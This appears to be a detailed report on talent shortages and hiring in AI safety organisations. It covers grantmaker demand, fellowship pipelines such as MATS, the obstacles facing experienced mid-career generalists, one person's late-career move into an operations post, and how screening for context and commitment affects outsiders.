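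The expectation of more money had already increased demand by the spring of 2026. Coefficient Giving, a funder, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could find and assess projects for them. It expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million, and said that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. It had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people than planned.

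More grantmaking should create more management jobs. The 2024 interviews suggest that organisations need managers once they reach about 20 staff, so every small group that uses a large grant to grow past that size would add to the demand. Other charities will be looking for experienced people at the same time. In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp described talent as increasingly scarce across philanthropy.

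Employers also have a reason to be careful about permanent senior posts. A commenter on a draft of Chen's questions for funders estimated at least a 10% chance that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies would fall drastically within two years. If that happened, an organisation that had doubled its staff because it expected donations would be in trouble.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a lack of staff was limiting Coefficient Giving's grants. In a comment on its post, he named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He couldn't see why Coefficient Giving found grantmaking so much harder than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away millions after a month or two of work by people who may not have six years in AI safety.

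Coefficient Giving replied that some of its grantees wanted to rely on other funders, some could only spend more on things below its standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. It also wanted most of its new hires to develop strategy, identify missing projects and find founders for them, which takes far longer than assessing applications. So the shortage of grantmakers results partly from the kind of grantmaking it has chosen to do.

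### Reasons for doubt

Some organisations don't report a shortage. A leader at one small, established research organisation said in 2026 that finding operations staff wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had filled its most recent vacancy. There may be many like it, since people seldom write publicly about hiring that is going well. This case suggests that the difficulty varies with an organisation's size, age and contacts, though a single referral doesn't show that the organisation could find another operations person if this one left.

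Even grantmaking, which involves large sums and difficult judgements, may not need much experience. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had told Alexander that the job needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Coefficient Giving disagreed, saying that it wanted several years of experience for some senior and specialist posts, but that its generalist grantmakers often came straight from university. It gave four examples, including Hazell, of people who had directed large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Another reader noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, so most new graduates shouldn't expect the same treatment.

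Coefficient Giving added that it could hire only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers. Juniors do well at grantmaking, which weakens the case for hiring experienced grantmakers, but they still need supervision, which strengthens the case for hiring experienced managers for them.

Some employers would also choose commitment over experience for management posts. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategic questions. Many organisations have trained and promoted their own junior staff instead of recruiting outside. One AI governance grantmaker went further, arguing that years of political advocacy teach people little about which policies work, because results are slow and hard to trace. The grantmaker had entered the profession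 young, so the argument supports their own career path. It also leaves out the more practical benefits of having worked in government, such as knowing whom to call.

The evidence on leaders and founders is mostly anecdotal. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. But this only compares what a funder wants with the applications it receives. It doesn't show how many capable people would start something else or never heard about the opportunity. Nobody seems to publish how many AI safety organisations start up each year or how many survive. A shortage of leaders can also be hidden when a reluctant researcher replaces a departing director, because the organisation then has no vacancy to report.

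Pay makes all these reports harder to interpret. The organisations BlueDot spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. When they say they can't find an experienced engineering lead, they mean at the salary they offer. None of the surveys covered whether a higher salary would have filled the post, or how long it had been open.

Employers most clearly lack people who combine experience with context and mission alignment. Suppose 300 people apply to be head of operations, one in ten has managed a growing organisation, and one in ten knows AI safety well. If the two traits were unrelated, the employer could expect three applicants with both. In practice there may be fewer, because someone who has spent 20 years running organisations elsewhere has had less time to learn about AI safety. The employer would turn away at least 27 people with the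 management experience it wanted, and could still have nobody to hire.

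## Why the usual ways in suit younger people

Experienced people who want to work in AI safety need to learn about the field and show that they share its goals. Most entrants do this through a series of courses, projects and fellowships. Older people do take part, but most of the programmes train researchers, and the later ones require participants to stop work for weeks or months with no promise of a job afterwards.

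### The research route

The standard route for a researcher is an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, a part-time project, a full-time fellowship and then a junior post. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz and colleagues (2026) give the usual sequence as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS. People often skip or repeat steps, and they can substitute other programmes for any of these.

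The table lists the terms of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, ARENA's autumn 2026 bootcamp and MATS's summer 2027 fellowship, and typical terms for the other two steps.

| Step | Time | Pay | Place | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 25 hours, over five days or five weeks | None, but free to take | Online | Open to all backgrounds |
| Technical bootcamp | Up to five weeks, full time | Expenses only | London | Selective |
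| Part-time project | About three months, in spare time | Usually none | Usually remote | Selective |
| Full-time fellowship | 12 weeks, often with 6–12 months more | $19,200, plus housing, food and travel | Berkeley or London | About 5% of applicants |
| Junior post | Full time | Junior salary | Often a major hub | No reliable figure |

The introductory course suits almost anyone, and even a parent with a job could fit it in. BlueDot Impact's course lasts five weeks, with groups of about eight people meeting online for two hours at a time after two to three hours of reading. But BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, several times the number of people in the whole field, so having taken a course does little to set an applicant apart.

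ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for technical safety research. An earlier round in 2026 covered food, accommodation and travel, but spending five weeks in London would use up most people's paid leave for the year. A project with SPAR, which pairs newcomers with a mentor, can fit around a job, though it takes evenings and weekends for about three months.

The fellowship is the hardest step to combine with an established career. MATS's *Summer 2025* sets a standard week of 40 hours. MATS may let an exceptionally strong candidate with other responsibilities work 20 hours, but not one who needs a J-1 visa to come to the US. It considers remote participation case by case, especially for people with family obligations, and the decision depends mainly on the mentor.

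MATS pays a stipend of $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, equivalent to about $83,000 a year, plus free housing and food. That is up from $1,250 a week ($15,000 in total) in summer 2026. LASR Labs, a similar programme in London, pays £11,000 for 13 weeks, equivalent to about £44,000 a year. A recent graduate might be very happy with either. A well-paid manager would be taking a pay cut, but the bigger difficulty is that the money stops after three months.

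MATS's summer fellowship runs from 1 June to 20 August, which fits into a university holiday. A student can spend the summer in Berkeley and return to their degree in the autumn, but an employee usually has to resign or persuade their employer to grant three months of unpaid leave.

Most applicants to these programmes are rejected. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% if only applicants who completed every stage are counted. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants. Pivotal typically accepts around 3%, and says comparable programmes accept 1–5%.

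Applying is also a lot of work. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 application as taking one to two hours, but later stages add to that. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application to an earlier round, with four hours on the general application, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test.

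If each application had a 5% chance of success and the results were independent, someone who applied to ten fellowships would have a 60% chance of getting none (0.95^10). Strong applicants have much better odds, and later applications take less time because programmes ask similar questions. But applicants can't know beforehand how strong they are, and someone who would have to give up a job has more reason to care about that uncertainty.

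Even a good applicant can't count on getting in. MATS (2026) found that the information in its applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test that MATS had used for several rounds predicted who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. References from AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection. Someone who has already done a project in the field can easily supply one, while a person with 20 years in another industry will mostly know referees from that industry.

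MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and attracts the more successful fellows, so the results are best read as an upper limit. MATS is also one of the best-known programmes, so its alumni may find work in the field more easily than alumni of other fellowships. About three-quarters of its fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months, which postpones the search for a permanent job.

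Someone who took every step once, with no gaps or rejections, would finish the fellowship after about eight months, or after 14 to 20 months with an extension. That is shorter than many doctorates, but for a 48-year-old who plans to retire at 65, 20 months is about a tenth of their remaining working life, and the route leads to a junior post.

### No second step for operators and managers

An operations director who finishes BlueDot's course has no equivalent of ARENA to go on to. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, Linnik and Ismaili (2026) concluded from eight interviews with people at AI safety organisations that researchers could usually see their next step, even if it was hard to reach, but generalists couldn't. Both authors are experienced generalists trying to enter the field at their own expense, which they acknowledge makes them more likely to see a gap.

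Linnik's own search is an example of this gap. Linnik, who had built up operations and finance departments at architecture and IT firms, spent a month in autumn 2025 looking for useful volunteer work. Of the 14 opportunities that seemed suitable, only five were ones where organisations had asked for help. Three of those five involved building an organisation, and all three projects still needed someone to lead them. None was a place on an existing team, where an outsider could have learned how the field works. Linnik also found six programmes for people outside research, applied to four and got into one.

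Topaz and colleagues write that generalists typically enter the field by running a strong university group and then hoping that a field-building organisation will hire them. Students run these groups, so a 45-year-old finance director could hardly take this route.

Far more training places exist for research than for other work. Topaz and colleagues, writing for Kairos and Constellation, counted more than 20 research fellowships behind the forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026. They found roughly seven fellowships for everyone else, with around 300 fellows in total, or one for about every seven or eight research fellows. Those places are also split among several quite different kinds of work. For field-building, Topaz and colleagues estimated that the existing programmes led to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

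The ratio looks less lopsided next to their estimate of the current workforce, a few hundred people in non-research jobs and a few thousand researchers. (That is more researchers than the entire field had in the 2025 headcount, so they must be using a broader definition.) But training has to match vacancies more than existing staff. Żurek counted job advertisements and found that research was a main skill in only 43%. If the other 57% are mostly non-research jobs, then just over a tenth of fellowship places prepare people for more than half of the advertised work.

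Programmes have started to change. Kairos and Constellation opened their residency for generalists in summer 2026, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. A two-week bootcamp in Oxford planned a generalist stream but dropped it. Operators and managers can apply to MATS's new track, but it is still a full-time fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, so it doesn't help people who can't leave their jobs or families for ten weeks.

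People without a programme to join often put together their own route from unpaid work. In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes six months of "treating my paid work like a side project". Marais redesigned the events page of one AI safety website, rebuilt another website, took a course and went to conferences. By June 2026 this had produced some promising leads but no confirmed contract. Marais called the effort needed "excessive" and doubted that many people would get as far.

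Marais had often heard that newcomers should write in public to prove their alignment and clear thinking, which seemed a poor use of time for someone like an operations specialist. Someone who was hiring generalists agreed in a reply that applicants should usually show success at the job they want, and that this seldom involves writing. Another reader thought such demands on experienced people simply reflected too many applicants and too little money. That may be partly true, but it doesn't explain why employers with hundreds of applicants say they still can't fill some roles.

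### How researchers end up as managers

Research also carries more prestige in AI safety than running an organisation. Linnik and Ismaili's reading of earlier publications suggested that people in the field often see operations as overhead, and that few plan a long career in it. In most large companies, ambitious employees compete to become managers because promotion brings more money and status. A technical researcher in AI safety who starts running an organisation may gain little of either, while taking on more responsibility and risk.

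Many organisers of student AI safety groups have practice running things, but most study computer science or a similar subject and aim for research, where the pay is usually better. Fellowships then choose people for their research ability. By the time an organisation needs a manager, nearly everyone it knows and trusts is a researcher, so it promotes one of them or recruits from past fellows. The organisation gets an inexperienced manager and less research from that person. An experienced manager from outside may never hear about the vacancy.

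Organisations can have good reasons for promoting a researcher to manager. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought even a strong project manager would struggle as a research manager without a background close to research. Another thought people could pick up the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. As AI systems take over more research tasks, more researchers may also be free to manage people, and some may turn out to be good at it.

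Some employers do hire people with long careers in other fields. By November 2026, research managers at MATS included people who had spent ten years as a US diplomat, ten as an actuary, 12 as a user researcher at Google and 18 as a senior software developer. Its chief of staff, a former research manager, had worked in industry for 15 years. Several of the research managers had taken AI safety courses or done research in the field before joining, so they hadn't come straight from their old jobs. MATS also employs dozens of research managers, so it can try people from different backgrounds more easily than an organisation with one such post. Still, its staff list is evidence that people with long careers elsewhere can do the work.

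### What a later move costs

A younger entrant gives up time and perhaps a starting salary, while someone in mid-career may have a mortgage and children or elderly parents to support. Even if a fellowship provides free housing, they still have to pay for their home elsewhere. In the US, their job may also provide the whole family's health insurance.

Older professionals also have less time to recover financially. Suppose a 50-year-old manager and their employer together put $22,500 a year into retirement savings. If the manager spends a year without work, they lose that year's salary as well as the contributions, which would have been worth about $40,500 at 65, assuming growth of 4% a year after inflation (22,500 × 1.04^15). A 25-year-old who misses a year of saving has four decades to make up for it.

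The move can also mean a loss of rank. A former head of department may become a fellow under a much younger mentor and then apply for junior posts. The loss could be lasting. In a reply to Linnik and Ismaili, someone who had run an AI safety group for Australia and New Zealand argued that employers could hire people who lacked alignment and a grasp of strategy, but only by severely limiting their chances of promotion. An accountant might accept that, but someone who used to run a company probably wouldn't unless they expected to learn the strategy quickly.

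People disagree about how quickly an experienced person can learn enough. Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees said that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most generalist roles in weeks. The same commenter doubted this and thought it would take a great deal of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides. If the interviewees are right, a long unpaid transition mostly wastes the person's time. But if newcomers do need that much mentoring, the field has to pay for it, or they will have to spend months working things out for themselves.

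People who live far from London or the San Francisco Bay Area face further obstacles. One mid-career entrant, who had spent 15 years as an editor in Russian-language media, pointed out that a livestream shows a conference's talks but not the conversations that lead to work. Attending in person means paying for travel and a ticket, taking time off and perhaps getting a visa. Travel grants exist, but students often find them easier to use than experienced professionals do.

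The former editor also thought that readers could mistake a second-language writer's unfamiliar phrasing, or different way of building an argument, for imprecise thinking. Many people in AI safety expect writers to state their uncertainty and spell out every assumption, so someone trained to show authority by drawing material together into a firm conclusion may seem to reason badly when they have only learned a different style. This is one person's experience, but the problem could matter a good deal in a field where newcomers often have to prove themselves in writing.

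The former editor also argued that these obstacles reinforce one another. Someone with an unfamiliar degree can make up for it by producing good work, but needs free time to do it and contacts who will look at it. A grant for living costs doesn't give someone in a distant city those contacts, and a free place at a conference doesn't pay for the months of work around it.

### Who runs out of money or gives up

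Later in 2026, Linnik and Ismaili interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had seriously tried to join the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while they had families to support. Three said they could afford the transition but knew others who couldn't. Three had received paid fellowships or career transition grants, which support people while they study or look for work.

Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep up the effort. Some people who had been through transition programmes described fellow participants, including some with long experience in technology, business and finance, who had decided the field wasn't open to them and gone elsewhere. Leaders of organisations meant to help people enter the field had advised some interviewees to consider another direction. Five of those who had spent a long time on the recognised routes were now building their own projects,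 and three more were considering it.

The seven of 18 interviewees who felt unable to go on had not necessarily stopped, and the group included people who had already found work in the field, so the figure isn't a dropout rate. Most interviewees had come forward after reading about the difficulties generalists face, so people who had struggled were probably more likely to take part. But the interviews would also have missed many people who gave up early, since they would have had little reason to keep reading about AI safety.

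### Jim Chapman's move

Jim Chapman has published an unusually detailed account of moving into the field late in his career. His son began telling him about effective altruism, rationality and the risks of AI in 2022. By 2023 Chapman was 57, could have retired within a year and had last applied for a job in 1994. He had degrees in mechanical and civil engineering and 30 years of experience, including 20 at an urban planning consultancy, where he was managing principal.

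Between late 2023 and December 2024 he spent about 740 hours on the career change, or more than 18 full-time weeks. Courses and career coaching took up 27% of the time, and conferences and individual meetings another 18%. He met about 140 people, usually for 20 to 30 minutes each. He spent 22% of the time studying alone, including listening to around 100 podcast episodes, and only 11%, or about 80 hours, applying for jobs.

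At first he assumed that little of his past work would be relevant. He didn't realize until about April 2024 that he should look for jobs that used his management skills. He then applied for senior posts such as head of operations and chief of staff. Three of the employers told him they had 130, 170 and 372 applicants.

| | 2024 | January to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities reviewed | Nearly 120 | 73 |
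| Job applications | 21 or 24 | 27 |
| Work tests | 5, of which 4 were paid | 7 |
| Pay for work tests | $540 for 9 hours | $1,510 for 27 hours |

In March 2025 he wrote that he had made 21 applications in 2024, but in a second account, written after he found a job, he gave the number as 24. He doesn't explain the difference. The later number fits better with the 50 rejections he reports, since 24 and 27 make 51 applications, one of which succeeded.

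Chapman applied to be head of operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was rejected, but the centre later hired him on contract to draw up its first operations budget. In November 2024 he joined a five-week programme for people who wanted to start AI safety organisations, which accepted about 10% of some 250 applicants. He had been reluctant to apply because he wanted a job rather than a company to run. Through the programme he met the researchers of Cadenza Labs, and he spent six months as their part-time, unpaid chief operating officer.

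On 3 June 2025 he became operations director at MATS. Three of his references came from work he had done during the transition, one from the Centre for Effective Altruism and two from the founders' programme, and only one came from his planning career. According to MATS, he was still leading the operations team in November 2026.

Chapman observed that he already had the core skills he offered MATS before he thought of changing careers. He had since gained knowledge of the field and met people in it who could vouch for him. This suggests that his 50 rejections had little to do with a lack of management ability, though he might also have become better at presenting himself, and he may have faced stronger candidates for some of the earlier jobs.

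Chapman's case shows that someone in their late fifties can enter the field and stay in a senior post. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who put in 740 hours and failed are much less likely to publish an account. It's also unclear which of his activities made the difference, and Chapman doubted that all of them were necessary. He described himself as very privileged, with a supportive family, enough money to work part time and no deadline for finding a job. Someone with the same skills but only six months of savings would have run out of money long before the offer came.

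One reader thought that a 57-year-old with decades of specialised knowledge would do more good by staying in his old career and donating money. Chapman accepted that this could be true, but he was somewhat burnt out and wanted to work on the problem himself. The reader's objection is serious for people in highly paid jobs, because they lose a month of donations for every month they spend looking for work in AI safety.

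*15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is also by someone who succeeded in entering the field, and in less time. A former school principal found a full-time job as an AI safety adviser over about a year. They had run a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, but had then worked in London as an evaluation specialist and impact consultant, which may have made the last step easier.

### Whether a hard route finds committed people

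Linnik and Ismaili consider whether such an uncertain and competitive path effectively filters out unsuitable people. Some of their interviewees also thought that anyone willing to apply at the field's current salaries had already shown a good deal of commitment.

This argument has become stronger as AI tools have made applying easier. A person with no interest in AI safety can now produce a fluent application in minutes, and an employer may receive hundreds of them. Chapman's two years of courses, meetings and unpaid work are much harder to fake. An organisation that trusts its staff to act on its behalf with little supervision has good reason to want such evidence.

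But the same obstacle doesn't affect everyone equally. Suppose two people each need a year without pay to find a job in the field. One is moderately worried about AI and has no dependants and $400,000 in savings. The other is much more worried, but has two children and enough money for two months. Only the first can finish the year, so the employer will meet only the less committed of the two. The former editor similarly described people who can study, volunteer and network for six months without meaningful income as receiving a subsidy from savings, family or a partner.

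Unpaid work also gives organisations an advantage over the people who do it, because people who hope for a reference find it hard to refuse requests. Marais had heard rumours of exploitation, and saw how it could happen when worried people need to work for free to get a job and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause.

Nobody appears to have compared people who came through the long route with people hired directly, so it isn't known whether the filter works. One of the organisations Linnik and Ismaili spoke to had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. That person picked up the context within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. This case shows that a capable person can sometimes do without the long apprenticeship, though a single success doesn't prove that direct hiring is safe.

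A short paid contract can test people's commitment and ability while leaving them much less dependent on savings. Chapman's budget for the Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, gave the centre something it needed and earned him money and a reference from inside the field.

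## How hiring rounds screen out experienced applicants

An experienced person who applies for an advertised job in AI safety may face written questions, a CV screen, a work test, several interviews and a trial. Some stages test whether applicants can do the job. Others test how well they know the field and how much they care about it, and people with long careers elsewhere often seem to fail those stages.

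Much of the evidence comes from two interview studies that Linnik and Ismaili published in 2026. For the first, they contacted about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. By publication, they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. The participants were senior staff, mostly at field-building and governance organisations, so the study covers little technical research. The second study added 25 interviews, 18 with professionals who had tried to join the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates with jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience.

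Linnik and Ismaili sorted what people had told them into themes. Their questions varied between conversations, so if seven people raised a problem, the others may have met it too. Linnik and Ismaili have reasons to find a problem, because they are job-seekers themselves, they began with the idea that the field needed a fellowship for generalists, and they are now testing their own solution. They did ask readers of the first study for contrary evidence.

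### The written application

Some suitable people probably never apply. Five interviewees from other fields described jobs that seemed to combine all of an organisation's unfinished tasks, and four mentioned job titles that don't match standard usage elsewhere. A chief of staff, for instance, can be a senior strategist at one organisation and a junior assistant at another.

The wording of a job advertisement can also put off older people. Burn, Firoozi and Ladd found that ageist language lowered both the average age of applicants and the share over 40. They concluded that such language could reduce the hiring of older workers roughly as much as direct discrimination does. Nobody appears to have checked AI safety advertisements for it.

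Those who do apply compete with hundreds of others. One organisation told Linnik and Ismaili that it received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reported screening times range from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes per candidate, so 670 applications would take roughly six to 56 hours. A manager with 30 seconds can recognise a well-known fellowship, but can hardly work out what someone achieved in 12 years at a regional health authority. Three organisations said they found experience from outside the field hard to interpret, and nine applicants didn't know which parts of their experience would count.

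Some people in the field also misjudge other professions. Several told a public health specialist with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in government, that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. But public health staff often have to act on new problems with too little information, which is much like what AI safety employers ask for.

The written questions can be just as difficult. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to reveal an applicant's values but depended on familiarity with the community, such as having attended its events or using its vocabulary. One person who matches candidates with jobs had to screen for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", none of which had a shared definition.

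In *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)*, the field-builder gergo (2026) reproduced the rejection email he sent to applicants for director of ENAIS, a European AI safety network. Some of them had more impressive records than his own but had never done field-building in AI safety. The strongest candidates usually had, and they had also tended to take recognised courses and attend several EA Global conferences. He also turned down people with less than about three years of field-building experience, so he wasn't simply favouring younger applicants. Field-building experience is clearly relevant to directing a field-building network. Conference attendance is a weaker sign of suitability, though it may show that a candidate already knows people the network would need to work with.

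AI tools have made written applications harder to trust. Some CVs now match the advertisement so closely that recruiters doubt they are real, and one recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. An honest applicant who follows the usual advice to tailor a CV to the job could easily look just as suspicious.

One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to go further. Kairos and Constellation reported zero to five for non-research jobs, but they counted only people who also met the requirements for context and mission alignment. The numbers come from different employers, so they can't be compared directly, but they are consistent with many applicants having the professional skills and lacking the context or mission alignment.

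### Work tests, interviews and trials

Work tests should help outsiders, because people can do well on them without knowing anyone in the field. Nearly all the employers in Linnik and Ismaili's first study relied on work tests when hiring for operations, though they disagreed about much else.

The tests don't always fit the job. Linnik and Ismaili heard of one that measured a different skill from the main one in the job description. Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired people in effective altruism for over ten years, argues in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025) that a good test is possible even for work that depends on judgement and conversation. 80,000 Hours' test for careers advisers lasts about two hours, mostly on a call where the candidate and a staff member discuss people the candidate might advise. But a test like this takes a lot of preparation, and an organisation often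 can't reuse it for its next vacancy.

Some experienced candidates also do badly in work trials. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant", while a candidate with a less obviously relevant background did much better because they set sensible priorities, worked thoroughly and used their own judgement. Employers therefore have some reason not to treat a long career as proof of ability, but they have just as much reason to check their tests against later performance, as MATS did with its coding test.

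Linnik and Ismaili collected eight accounts of experienced candidates whose interviewers were still learning to assess their kind of work. Some interviewers were early in their careers or relied heavily on AI-written questions. An interviewer who has never managed a budget may struggle to judge whether a confident answer about budgets is any good.

Hutchinson prefers unstructured interviews, in which the questions can change during the conversation. A fixed list of questions keeps the difficulty the same for everyone, but it stops the interviewer from following up on an unexpected strength or weakness. An unstructured interview could help someone with an unusual career, but it could equally help a candidate who shares the interviewer's friends and vocabulary.

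Psychologists who study hiring have generally found that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. One reader of Hutchinson's post had made nearly all of their most successful hires through a well-designed process, and suspected that they were drawn to looser interviews because structured ones are boring. Several readers recommended a compromise: ask everyone the same main questions, then ask follow-ups. This seems well suited to experienced outsiders, who could explain unfamiliar work and still face the same criteria as everyone else.

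The last stages can involve several days at the organisation's office, which is difficult for people with jobs, families or visa problems. One established organisation flew in its two finalists for a week. Employers also check references. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, and few outsiders have either advantage.

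One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. They did two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. The candidate told Linnik and Ismaili that a higher-level job in another industry would have required less. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know the work they had already submitted.

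### What employers mean by context

Experienced applicants who fail early often lack context. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) described a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and didn't get past the first round. The applicant didn't understand why at first, but told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after going to an EA Global conference shortly afterwards.

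His explanation uses a chart with skills on the vertical axis and context on the horizontal one. A company director who has just finished an introductory course would be near the top left, and a student who has spent two years running an AI safety group would be near the bottom right. People closer to the top right have a better chance of getting a job, though each job calls for a different mix. The chart is only an illustration, based on gergo's conversations with dozens of professionals at conferences. It shows why another five years of management experience might not help the director, since it would add skills when the employer wants more context.

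Context here includes knowing what the main organisations do and how they expect to reduce risk, having volunteered in the field, and recognising terms such as "s-risk" (a risk of suffering on an enormous scale). It also includes familiarity with half a dozen or more books, the field's leading thinkers and best-known opponents, and the effects of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

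Some jobs clearly require some of this knowledge, such as grantmaking, where people have to know which organisations exist and what they are trying to do. It is less clear why a head of finance should know the motives of the field's opponents. When a reader objected that a name on the list would be no use to job-seekers, gergo removed it, so even people inside the field may find it hard to say what counts as context.

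David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, required applicants to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about how soon very capable AI might arrive. They had to understand the ideas but didn't need to know terms such as "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI would improve once it reached a certain level). Kristoffersson thought groups in the field had hired too much from their own circles, but warned applicants that other managers might not share this view.

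According to 80,000 Hours, one reason employers want senior operations and strategy staff to know about AI safety already is that these staff make decisions that depend on the organisation's beliefs. A charity whose leaders expect a serious risk of human extinction within ten years may want to spend its reserves now, while a typical finance director would try to build them up. A director who didn't understand the leaders' reasoning would have to keep asking them what to do. This applies much less to well-defined work, and 80,000 Hours says that employers usually expect less knowledge of AI safety for jobs like building a personnel or IT system.

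Employers also want people who will fit in and enjoy the work. 80,000 Hours compares this to joining a political party or a climate charity, where people tend to be happier and do better work if they believe in its aims. This is a good reason to look for commitment but a weaker one to require detailed knowledge, because someone can believe in an organisation's aims before learning about the rest of the field.

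The remaining reason is that much of the knowledge is unwritten and takes time to pick up, and busy staff hesitate to spend time teaching it. To address this, some organisations now run reading groups for new staff, send them to conferences or give them more mentoring.

In gergo's view, context matters less in jobs such as operations and communications, and more in field-building, raising money from the field's own funders, and middle and upper management. This is a problem for people with long careers, because management is the work they would otherwise be best qualified to do.

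### How long context takes to learn

Some interviewees thought a few weeks would be enough to learn the context needed for most generalist roles, and gergo likewise told experienced people that they could improve their knowledge of the field fairly quickly. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving a personal view, replied that it could take much longer for some senior jobs. For example, a venture capitalist who wanted to become a grantmaker might need to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies for reducing AI risk, and what other funders were likely to support.

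The former head of the Australian and New Zealand group suspected that people who talked about weeks had low standards. People can easily reduce others' views of AI risk to a few bullet points and believe they have understood them, a mistake the commenter admitted to making.

People probably disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Somebody who organises fellowships could start with modest context and learn the rest from colleagues, while somebody who decides which research to fund needs much more from the beginning. Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to learn enough for either job. Employers could start by recording when each outside hire could first make important decisions without help.

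### Mistaking a lack of context for a lack of commitment

An applicant can have mission alignment, meaning commitment, without context, meaning knowledge, or the reverse. In a hypothetical hiring round, a hospital manager worries a great deal about AI and has saved for two years so that she can afford a lower salary. The application form asks for her "timelines", meaning her estimate of when very powerful AI will arrive. She doesn't know the term and writes about project deadlines. A recent graduate who mainly wants an interesting job gives a fluent answer with a probability for each decade. He looks more committed, although his answer shows only that he knows the vocabulary.

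Linnik and Ismaili suspected that this happens quite often, because most employers can't assess context and commitment separately. The usual evidence combines the two. For example, BlueDot, which has an interest in employers valuing its free course, says they treat it as a strong signal of motivation. Finishing a course shows that someone has given up time, but so does reading the same material alone, which earns no certificate.

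Employers in the first study disagreed about whether mission alignment or professional skill should come first. Some put alignment ahead of everything else because they thought they could teach context but couldn't make somebody care. Others put skill first and, given the field's salaries, largely took commitment for granted. The same applicant could therefore do well with one organisation and fail at the next. One job-seeker tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether the employer seemed to want alignment or competence.

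A committed applicant might still dislike working in the field. Colleagues may expect them to explain every step of their reasoning, and may ignore professional customs the applicant takes for granted. Whether the applicant would mind this is worth finding out before making an offer, but it's a separate question from whether they care about AI risk or know the right terms.

An employer could learn more by asking about each quality directly. To judge commitment, it could ask what the applicant has already done or given up out of concern about AI. For context, it could give the applicant a short briefing on the organisation's strategy and ask what they would do with an unexpected grant. The briefing would give an outsider the facts an insider already has, so the answer would depend more on judgement.

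### A committed junior or an experienced outsider

For senior posts that need a lot of context, gergo expects many managers to choose someone less experienced who knows the field and shares its aims, rather than risk arguments with an older professional about which AI risks matter most. The junior candidate may also have worked with people the manager trusts and be able to stand in for the organisation's leaders sooner.

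But the junior hire then has to learn to manage people, and the staff have to put up with the new manager's mistakes. Several participants in the first study thought the field already had plenty of motivated juniors and lacked people with years of practice in management, communications or dealing with institutions. The participant who had done the most hiring looked for operations staff from the nonprofit sector, where people learn about legal duties and the timing of grants. A finance director from a charity might therefore need less time to adjust than one from a bank.

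The choice between an outsider and a junior depends on who can learn what they lack faster. If an outsider needs two months to learn the organisation's strategy and a junior needs five years to become a good manager, the outsider is usually the better choice. The junior may be the better choice for a post on a two-person team where most decisions depend on AI strategy. Nobody has compared how the two kinds of hire turn out.

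Seven of the job-seekers thought employers were too cautious, and Linnik and Ismaili heard of some that explicitly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. The job-seekers contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to take risks with grants. But caution can make sense for an individual organisation, because supervisors are scarce and gergo noted that funders can see a dismissal as a warning sign.

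Employers are also likely to overestimate how well their caution works. They see every bad hire they make, but as one of Hutchinson's readers pointed out, they never find out how good the rejected candidates were. A reply to Hutchinson's post said that employers can watch how these people do at similar organisations. That works only for candidates whom another organisation in the field hires, so it misses experienced outsiders whom every organisation rejects for the same reason.

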